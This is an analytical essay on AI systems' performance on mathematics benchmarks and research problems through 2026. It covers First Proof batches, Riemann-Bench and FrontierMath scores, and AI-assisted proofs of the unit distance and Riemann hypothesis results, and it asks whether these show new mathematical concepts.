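By April 2025, AI systems had almost no room left to improve on AIME. Garre and colleagues cite a score of 99.5 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini when it could run Python programs. At the 2024 IMO, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini with Deep Think scored 35, equivalent to five complete solutions out of six, and became the first AI system that IMO coordinators certified at gold-medal standard. OpenAI reports the same score for one of its models.

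He, who helped write FrontierMath's Tier 4, recalls that people had expected AI models to stay below 5 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3, but the models reached 10 to 25 per cent within months. On Tier 4, models from April 2025 scored close to zero. The best score was about 10 per cent by October 2025, and Claude Fable had reached about 90 per cent by summer 2026. OpenAI claims 98 per cent in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026, so part of the rise may come from better answer keys.

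Riemann-Bench scores rose even faster. In April 2026, Garre and colleagues ran seven models 100 times on each problem, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts. By the end of October, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 74.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 72 per cent on their leaderboard.

### First Proof's three batches

The first batch of First Proof, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The human proofs could be up to five pages long, anyone could take part, and the organisers did not grade the results. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently wrote proofs for all ten problems, but only two proofs held up. OpenAI used a model that it was still training and judged six of its proofs likely to be correct, then withdrew one. For some problems, people at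 OpenAI picked the best of a few attempts, so the model did not produce these results on its own. A Gemini system has been credited with six of the ten.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. Abouzaid and colleagues asked contributors for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the contributors gave each problem to several models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose.

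OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams then took the test, and between them they solved seven problems. The best was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which a ChatGPT model can consult Claude and Gemini models when it gets stuck. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved six or seven problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The counts are uncertain because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions.

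Results on individual problems are more informative than the totals. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar question. Howlett reports that on another problem, an AI system carried out a strategy that the contributors had considered too tedious to pursue. On problem 5, about equations with random terms, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. So some successes depended on knowledge of the literature or on persistence, and at least one may have involved a new idea. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry.

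The third batch, in October, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A blank answer scored zero, which gave systems a reason not to submit proofs that were probably wrong. The table takes its list of systems from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) and its counts from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*.

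| System | Main AI models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that the whole test cost $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra. ProofCouncil solved two more problems at about 52 times the cost, or roughly $930 for each extra problem. Both totals were lower than in the second batch, when OpenAI's model cost $117 and ProofCouncil $3,200. Referees found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and only four of Astra's. But MerLean, another harness that uses Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone.

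Humanize, built on Kimi K3, was the only entrant to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. The extra spending did not make up for the weaker model, although a different harness might have produced better results with Kimi K3.

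The best results improved while the limit on human proofs rose from five pages to twelve. If every human proof were as long as the limit allowed, and the chance of success were the same on every page, a solver that completed 70 per cent of eight-page proofs would complete only 59 per cent of twelve-page ones. To complete 90 per cent of the twelve-page proofs, it would have to cut its error rate per page from about 4.4 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

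This overstates what the batches can establish. The limit is a maximum, and AI systems need not follow the human proof. Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system that solves half of all such problems would solve at least seven out of ten about 17 per cent of the time. The rise from seven to nine could easily come from an easier set of problems.

The table puts the main results from all levels in order of date.

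| Date | Level | System | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AIME 2025 | o4-mini with Python | 99.5% | Garre and colleagues |
| July 2025 | IMO 2025 | Gemini with Deep Think | 35 of 42 points, certified | Garre and colleagues |
| July 2025 | IMO 2025 | OpenAI model | 35 of 42 points, company's claim | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best model | About 10% | He |
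| February 2026 | First Proof, first batch | OpenAI model in training | Five or six of 10 claimed, no formal grading | The Sociable |
| April 2026 | Riemann-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | Garre and colleagues |
| May 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48%, company's claim | Garre and colleagues |
| June 2026 | First Proof, second batch | ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 of 10 | Howlett |
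| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 98%, company's claim | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | First Proof, third batch | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | First Proof |
| October 2026 | Riemann-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.4% | Garre and colleagues |

### Does a sudden drop show a difference in kind?

Models of the same generation scored almost 100 per cent on AIME but below 10 per cent on Riemann-Bench. Garre and colleagues argue that this drop illustrates a qualitative difference between competition and research mathematics. Their conclusion depends on the premise that scores would have fallen gradually if research problems were just longer than competition problems.

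The observation is less certain than it seemed in April. Six of the seven models in the original paper appear on the October leaderboard, and all six score much higher there.

| AI model | Score in the April paper (%) | Score on the October leaderboard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 27.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11.2 |
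| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 8.0 |

The leaderboard gives no reason for the change. Every score on it is a multiple of 0.8 per cent, which would fit five attempts instead of 100 at each of 25 problems, but fewer attempts would not raise the average. The models may have had more time to reason or better tools, or the problems or the answer checker may have changed. If the problems are the same, these models could already solve many of them under better conditions; if not, the two columns are results from different tests. Either way, a score below 10 per cent is weak evidence about what models of that generation could do.

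The comparison also skips the levels in between. In May 2026 Google reported a score of 48 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, and three months earlier AI systems had apparently solved about half of First Proof's first batch of problems. Different systems scored 6 per cent on Riemann-Bench, but these results suggest that the drop looks so abrupt partly because the comparison is between an easy contest and an especially hard collection.

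Length alone can produce a steep fall in scores, so the premise about length is wrong. AIME contestants have about 12 minutes per problem, while an expert estimated that the sample problem from Riemann-Bench would take 40 to 50 hours, or 200 to 250 times as long. In the reliability model from the discussion of proof length, with 12-minute blocks in place of single steps, a solver who gets through each block with probability 0.99 would finish 225 blocks about 10 per cent of the time. This is close to the drop that Garre and colleagues describe, even though every block is equally hard.

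Small differences at the top of the contest scale also have large effects in this model. Solvers who score 98, 99 and 99.5 per cent on AIME have chances of about 1, 10 and 32 per cent of completing 225 blocks. Human hours are only a rough substitute for the number of steps, so these figures can't establish that length caused the low scores, but they do show that nobody could have predicted the research score from a contest score so close to the maximum.

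Garre and colleagues analyse one failure in detail. A model working on the problem about Hahn series replaced the definitions in the question with an unrelated theory of "generalized scales" and supported it with a theorem that doesn't exist. Its answer, 2²⁹⁹, was wrong by orders of magnitude. This does not look like an accumulation of small mistakes, and similar substitutions occurred on other problems, so there probably was a real difference from contest problems. But the model had trouble with given definitions and specialised knowledge, and the problem did not require it to invent a concept. Even if the argument from the drop in scores worked, it would support the knowledge-based account of difficulty at least as well as the one based on new ideas.

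### Does falling in order show a single axis?

The opposite argument relies on the speed of progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025, and by September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI claimed to have solved almost every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4. If research required an ability that contests do not, scores should have stalled after the contests. Instead they kept rising, and AI systems succeeded at the easier levels first, as they would if every level measured the same ability. OpenAI has since claimed further results on famous open problems, including three it announced on 26 October, though Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company has withheld one of the proofs.

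This is good evidence that research problems with known, fairly short solutions are within reach of current methods, but much weaker evidence that competition and research mathematics lie on a single axis of difficulty.

The order in which AI systems master these collections depends partly on how people build them. Epoch AI created Tier 4 after models did better than expected on Tiers 1 to 3, and First Proof tried its second batch on existing models before testing. If a collection contains problems that current systems cannot solve, AI systems will master it later than the collections they have already mastered, whatever makes its problems hard. If the organisers had chosen long calculations one year and obscure definitions the next, AI systems would still have mastered them in that order.

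The systems also trained on new data between levels. He lists reinforcement learning with checkable rewards among the main changes behind recent progress, with Lean as the most reliable way to check a proof. A developer could use this kind of training on contest problems first and research problems later, and training on one might do little to improve results on the other. In the experiment on failed research attempts, one set of contest-style data raised small models' contest scores but not their average research score. Outsiders cannot check whether training carries over more in larger models without knowing what those models trained on.

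He also credits teams of agents that check one another's work, the use of outside programs, and the much greater computation that systems now spend on each question. Three of the five systems in First Proof's third batch, including the top two, could search the web. Such aids can raise a system's score on research problems even if the underlying model is no better at mathematics.

Tier 4 and First Proof also require different kinds of answers. According to He, a Tier 4 answer must be an exact number with at least about 20 digits, so guessing is hopeless, but no proof is required. One public sample problem asks for a whole number of about 70 digits that depends on the limit of a complicated expression. A solver could in principle estimate the limit by computer and find a polynomial that fits its digits, but First Proof's referees would reject such a solution because it doesn't prove that the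 answer is right.

He concludes from Tier 4 that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90 per cent of the time. First Proof suggests that this is too high for a single model that has to supply a proof. A model that solved 98 per cent of the problems in both collections would get seven or fewer out of ten less than once in 1,000 tests, so the gap between Astra's two results is probably not luck. The need to supply proofs, harder problems or both may explain it. A model that solved 90 per cent would still get seven or fewer about 7 per cent of the time, so ten problems are too few to rule out He's figure.

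Finally, scores can rise together because they have common causes. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but height is not a measure of vocabulary. Larger models, more computation and better tools could improve insight, execution and knowledge at the same time, even if these remain separate abilities.

A fairer test of the single axis compares different models at one point in time. In October, Astra scored 72 per cent on Riemann-Bench and Kimi K3 scored 37.6 per cent. In the Rasch model, this puts Astra ahead by about 1.45 units of ability. If Astra's chance of solving a First Proof problem is 70 per cent, Kimi K3's should be about 35 per cent. Humanize, which was built on Kimi K3, failed on all ten problems, and the chance of that at 35 per cent per problem is roughly 1 in 80.

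The result counts against the simplest version of the single axis, but not decisively. If Astra's true success rate is only 50 per cent, Kimi K3's drops to 19 per cent and the chance of ten failures rises to about 1 in 8. The harness may also have made Kimi K3 perform worse, as MerLean may have done with Astra. Since Astra did better on both collections, a single ability could still explain the results if First Proof separates strong from weak models more sharply than Riemann-Bench does, perhaps because it requires writing a proof that satisfies a referee.

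### What scores can show without training data

A score on unpublished problems can show that a system did not simply recall the answers, but not that it extrapolated, which would require problems outside the range of its training data. Nobody had published a solution to problem 2 of First Proof's second batch, for example, but systems solved it by adapting a published proof that their training data may well have included. The new approach to problem 5 is better evidence of originality, although a proof can differ from the human one and still combine methods common in the literature.

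Scores are more useful for refuting claims about what AI systems cannot do than for supporting them. Each of the ten problems in the third batch was solved by at least one system, setting aside faults in exposition and citation. Anyone who thinks that research requires an ability these systems lack must explain why none of those problems required it. One possible answer is that the problems were well posed and had proofs of at most 12 pages, which leaves out much of research. A low score is harder to interpret, because a system can fail for lack of time, tools or knowledge of a definition.

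A better experiment would start with two copies of the same model, one trained on mathematics up to the undergraduate level and the other on research papers as well. Both would receive the same contest training, then take the same tests with the same harness and budget, writing proofs at every level. Referees would grade the proofs without knowing which copy wrote them. If the first copy did almost as well as the second on research problems, that would be strong evidence of easy-to-hard generalization. If it did well on contests but failed on research, the likely reason would be that it hadn't been trained on research papers.

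The experimenters could then vary one source of difficulty at a time. Some research problems would include every definition and standard lemma the solver needs, to reduce the role of knowledge. Some would come in short and long versions that use the same methods, and others would include a hint that reveals the unusual step. First Proof already asks contributors to record, before testing, what is new in their argument, the proof's general strategy and how hard they think the problem is. With several hundred problems instead of ten, researchers could compare results between problems that differ in these respects.

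They would also need to choose problems without looking at which ones current models fail. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) partly does this by testing language models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers. Such a sample represents ordinary research better than a list of famous successes, and recent problems are less likely to appear in the training data. But when a conjecture remains unsolved, researchers can't tell from that result which ability the models lacked.

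Training two copies of a frontier model would be extremely expensive, and open-weight models do not solve the problem, because published weights do not reveal the training data. First Proof could more cheaply use material it has already published to run June's version of ProofCouncil on October's problems, with the same models and web search turned off. Those models cannot have trained on solutions that came out months later, so the result would show how much of the rise from about seven to nine came from better systems and how much from different problems.

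## What AI solutions to open problems show about new ideas

The contributors to First Proof had already proved every statement they supplied, so existing concepts were known to be enough. Nobody knows in advance whether existing concepts are enough to solve an open problem. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Since then, AI systems have helped prove results that many mathematicians expected to take decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's description still holds if these proofs also apply only known techniques, but mathematicians understand some of them far better than others.

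### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A good arrangement starts from a square grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a² + b², where a and b are whole numbers, and some numbers can be written as such a sum in many ways. Each point far enough from the edge has 8 others at squared distance 5, 16 at squared distance 65 and 32 at squared distance 1,105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1,105 gives each of these points 32 neighbours at unit distance.

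The number doubles because 65 is 5 × 13 and 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17. In the number system a + bi, where i² = −1, each of these primes splits into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), so each prime adds a choice between two factors. But each further prime is larger and requires a much bigger grid, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that n points have at most n^(1+o(1)) unit distances, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

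Liu reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 with a construction from algebraic number theory. The construction replaces the numbers a + bi with number fields of higher and higher degree, where the degree is the number of rational coefficients needed to write each member. In a suitable field of high degree, one small prime splits into many factors and so offers many choices. The whole numbers of such a field usually become too thinly spread as the degree rises, but Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that there are infinite towers of fields where, relative to the degree, this doesn't happen.

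Suppose that raising the degree by one multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 1.1. Degree d then gives n = 1,000ᵈ points, each with about 1.1ᵈ neighbours, or about n^0.014. The number of unit distances therefore grows like n^1.014. These figures are invented, but any fixed factors greater than 1 would also refute the conjecture, because the exponent would stay the same amount above 1 as n grows.

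Nine mathematicians checked and explained the proof, and Liu writes that many consider it worthy of a top journal because the method is novel. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Thomas Bloom cites the result as an example of a new connection to existing work, which lets combinatorialists use deep results from class field theory. Both descriptions are right, because number theorists had known the towers for decades, but using them to arrange points in the plane was new. So the proof contains a new idea, and of the five demands on a solver described earlier, it meets the demand to join known ideas from distant fields. We can be fairly sure that it introduces no important new definition, because the argument takes 18 pages in ordinary prose and specialists have read it.

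Number theory had been part of the problem since 1946, because Erdős's grid relied on how primes split in the system a + bi. The new step was to use number fields of unbounded degree. That is a smaller leap than Furstenberg's from evenly spaced numbers to dynamical systems, though specialists had not made it in 80 years.

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If two companies' models can find the connection, any strong system that had read the literature in both fields could probably have found it. But the second result is weaker evidence than the first if anyone running the model already knew that the conjecture was false, because they would have known which answer to look for.

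### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Riemann used in 1859 to study how the primes are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. This limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

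On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it too unreadable to release.

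International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. The approach had a precedent in 1969, when Stepanov found a new proof of a related statement about equations over finite number systems. He constructed a function that vanishes several times at every solution. If it vanishes M times at each solution and has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, there are at most D/M solutions.

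Mathematicians normally define repeated zeros using derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead chained together many theta lifts, with each lift representing one repetition. Theta lifts are an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says Claude proposed a chain of about √x lifts for a sum over primes up to x, which amazed him. He also says some of the ideas they had worked out in a simpler setting were new. His account is the only evidence of who contributed what.

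*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean files, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how far a weighted sum over the primes up to x can differ from its expected value. A zero with real part above ½ would make this difference swing too widely. At x = 10¹², for example, a zero with real part 0.75 would cause swings of the order of 10⁹, while the hypothesis allows only about 10⁶. The first step uses the estimate to rule out every zero with real part above ½. The second rules out those with real part below ½, using a known symmetry of the zeta function that pairs each zero on one side of ½ with one on the other.

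Any new concept is therefore most likely to be in the estimate. The estimate draws on established subjects, including theta lifts, Galois representations (which use matrices to describe symmetries among the roots of equations) and bounds like those in Iwasawa theory, which studies infinite towers of number fields. It is unclear from the guide whether combining them required a new definition.

### A checked proof that people do not yet understand

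The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, and dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Several checking programs then accepted the proof. For two of these programs, there is a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

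Comparing the statements was an important check. In September OpenAI had released a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement captured the intended problem. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's small checking program in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

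So there is very little doubt that the proof is correct. Official recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November.

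Mathematicians can verify the proof without understanding it, because a checker confirms that each step follows but doesn't show which steps matter or whether a definition is new. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the result, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

The first attempts at explanation make it easier to follow how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the estimate, but neither gives a full human-readable proof of the estimate itself, which is the hard part. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working draft with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, and released the current version on 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without fully proving any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives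 a shorter derivation but does not derive the key arithmetic bound either.

Rubinstein reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau posted a much shorter version of the Lean proof, written with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and its readable edition about 300,000, and the compact one passed the same kinds of checks as the original. The original was therefore more than 200 times as long as it had to be, so its length of 17 million lines is weak evidence of how difficult the mathematics is. The compact edition is also shorter than the Lean proof of the unit distance result, which has 1.2 million lines.

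Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, looked for evidence of breadth in the original files. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to 35 fields of mathematics with Claude's help. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29 per cent of its links between steps joined two fields, both the highest of the five. Zador writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

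His map supports the idea that the proof connects distant fields, but it could not have detected a new concept. It places each file in an existing field according to the names in it, so it would put a new definition in whichever field its name most resembled. The comparison is also rough, because two of the five proofs had to be sorted by a cruder method than the others.

The table applies the five demands to both results.

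| Demand | Unit distance disproof | Riemann hypothesis proof |
|---|---|---|
| Use a given definition never met before | No: the question concerns only points and distances | No: the statement uses standard terms |
| Recall a specialised definition or result | Yes: infinite towers of number fields | Yes: theta lifts, Galois representations and much else |
| Join known ideas from distant fields | Yes, almost certainly | Probably, but the evidence so far consists of early guides and an automated map |
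| Introduce a new definition | Probably not | Unknown |
| Build a theory | No | Unknown, and partly dependent on what mathematicians do with it later |

Epoch AI's statement therefore still fits the unit distance disproof and the Jacobian counterexample, which van den Essen rebuilt from elementary choices after seeing it. The Riemann proof may be the first exception, but nobody has yet identified a new concept in it.

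### How many attempts lie behind the successes

Famous results don't show how often AI systems fail. Epoch AI describes its Open Problems as a way to provide a denominator, the number of significant problems against which to count successes. OpenAI provided a rough denominator in October 2026 when, according to Liu, it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. The success rate was about 9 per cent if each family counts as one solved problem, or about 18 per cent if each manuscript does.

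About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Those 17 are 2.4 per cent of the total, but a few days is very little time to check hundreds of research papers. All eleven OpenAI preprints that OSVerify checked had mistakes, though their main conclusions held. The share of manuscripts needing correction is therefore probably much higher, while the share with false main results may still be low.

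Success rates are lower when counted over other sets of problems. Liu reports that in a study published in February, Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, solved four open Erdős problems on its own out of 700 studied, or 0.6 per cent. On FrontierMath Erdős, the best system solved 2 of the 68 conjectures within Epoch AI's fixed budget, or 3 per cent. With only two successes, that system's underlying rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 per cent.

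These percentages measure different things. The rate on FrontierMath Erdős is low partly because of the benchmark's budget and Lean requirement. People and AI systems working without those limits had settled 17 of its 68 conjectures by late October. OpenAI could choose which problems to attempt and how much computation to spend on each. If it favoured problems that seemed promising, its success rate would be higher than on a random sample of open problems.

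None of the denominators is a count of new ideas. To estimate how often AI systems produce them, specialists would have to read a random sample of the 372 families and classify the methods. So far they have done this only for some of the best-known results. Bloom similarly considers a score inadequate for Open Problems, and suggests asking whether the methods are new, whether they solve other problems and whether they change how people understand an area.

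### Selection towards problems that suit AI

Many of the best-known AI results are constructions or counterexamples. Besides the unit distance disproof and the Jacobian counterexample, Liu lists Hadamard matrices, which are square arrays of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which no example had been known. A computer can check such an array quickly, so a system can try many candidates and discard the failures.

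Open Problems favours this kind of result by design. Dan Romik, a mathematician on its editorial board, notes in Epoch AI's commentary that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify for the collection, while a proof would not. Bloom likewise warns that the constructions it requires may be especially suitable for AI. Success on the collection would therefore be weaker evidence of ability on problems where the solver must prove that every object of some kind has a property. Mathematicians often develop general theories to solve such problems.

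Before the Riemann proof, Romik also expected at least one dramatic new AI result within a year, but thought that for at least that long any breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly produce counterexamples or rare objects. The first part came true, but the Riemann proof contradicts the second, since it is long even in its compact form and establishes a statement about infinitely many zeros. Selection for easily checked constructions can't explain that success. However, nobody outside the companies knows how many other famous problems their systems attempted without success.

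### How opinions changed during 2026

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, doubted whether AI systems had come up with new concepts. By the time Bloom wrote his commentary for Epoch AI, after the unit distance disproof, he thought that AI had used existing ideas in creative and unexpected ways. He compared existing knowledge to a spiky shape with many gaps inside its convex hull, the region that a rubber band stretched around the shape would enclose. AI systems had proved very good at filling the gaps, but he considered it an open question whether they could push the boundary outwards.

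The picture is helpful but hard to make precise. If each point is described by a few measurements, anyone can check whether a new point lies inside the hull of the old ones. But with thousands of measurements, almost every new point lies outside, even one that closely resembles its neighbours. Nobody has a way of measuring mathematical ideas that would show which side of the boundary a proof is on, so in practice people who know the field have to judge.

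Daniel Litt, another member of the editorial board, wrote in the same commentary that AI systems were starting to do interesting new mathematics. He thought it would be clear only in hindsight whether a solution did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computation. He added that solutions to some of the open problems may already be implicit in the literature.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. According to Zador, Tao said in October, five weeks before the proof, that AI still couldn't make progress on the problem and that something beyond current AI was needed. He thought people and AI might make further progress together around 2050.

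Tao's timing was far off, but his view in March may still be right. A proof that joins theta lifts to prime sums in a new way would satisfy the second of his two alternatives without any new theory. Expert forecasters were surprised too. Understanding AI reports that they had put the chance of anyone solving another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

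Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that at first glance the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That weaker statement says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Keating said the October proof relied on many things people had toyed with but not put together. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of the Riemann proof was conceptual theory-building and how much used existing techniques.

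Yates (2026) takes a stronger view in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Writing on 27 November, he expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. He suggests that it may be mathematics' Move 37, after the move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and that commentators first took for a mistake. Go players could study that move within the game they already knew, but mathematicians cannot make a comparable judgement of the Riemann proof until they can follow the estimate.

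Over the year, opinion changed a lot on which theorems AI systems can help prove, but less on whether they can produce new concepts. In the summer, Bloom said that AI had relied on existing ideas, and in November, Maynard said only that nobody knew yet.

### Does solving a famous problem require a new concept?

Many people inferred from the fame of the Riemann hypothesis that a system able to prove it must have gone beyond human concepts. This inference depends on existing concepts not being enough, and the proof is itself evidence about whether they were. Suppose that on 19 November an observer gave an 80 per cent chance that the hypothesis needed a new concept, and thought a team using AI had a 20 per cent chance of proving it within a year if existing concepts were enough and a 2 per cent chance if not. The probability that existing concepts were enough and a proof would follow was then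 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that a new concept was needed and a proof would follow was 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. After the announcement, the observer should give only a 29 per cent chance that a new concept was needed.

The numbers are invented, and an observer who thought AI equally likely to succeed either way would stay at 80 per cent. But anyone who doubted that AI could invent concepts should take a sudden success as evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Experts have misjudged how hard a problem was before, as Hardy did with the prime number theorem.

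A human proof could provide another comparison. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people could prove the result with their own concepts, although Claude might still have used different ones.

Human direction also complicates the inference. Alpöge chose the approach, which may have been the unusual step that everything else depended on. A single successful collaboration can't show how much the human or the AI could have done alone. Other systems' contributions are easier to separate from human ones. OpenAI credits no human authors for its 722 manuscripts. Liu reports that the Pharos harness found its new proof in algebraic geometry autonomously, while GPT-6 Astra, the model it runs on, failed on the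 same problem even with expert guidance. In that case, organising the search seems to have mattered more than human advice.

Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. Claude's approach did involve a large search, but the comparison understates how much judgement a proof requires. A chess program can list every legal move, whereas a prover must choose which lemmas to state. A large search also does not rule out a new concept, since the solver may find a useful definition along the way. But it does make the solver harder to compare with people, who never had the chance to make as many attempts.

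The literature may also contain more of the answer than anyone realised. Rubinstein's draft includes a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses, which should help mathematicians see which parts of the proof are new. Liu reports that when OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their unpublished work, which would make those ideas look new to anyone who hadn't seen it.

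A useful concept may also emerge only after the first proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes a lecture by Tao on giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Kummer's ideal numbers became far more widely useful after Dedekind reworked them as ideals. Similarly, a person or AI system outside the original collaboration may introduce a new definition that simplifies the Riemann estimate.

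The compact Lean proof makes it more practical to run the test described earlier, which checks for a new concept by giving some solvers a definition as a hint. Mathematicians could list the proof's definitions and remove those found in Mathlib or in anything published before 20 November 2026. Most of the definitions missing from Mathlib will probably be standard concepts that nobody had yet written in Lean. If an important-looking definition remains, researchers could run the test on the part of the estimate that uses it, with AI models trained before that date.
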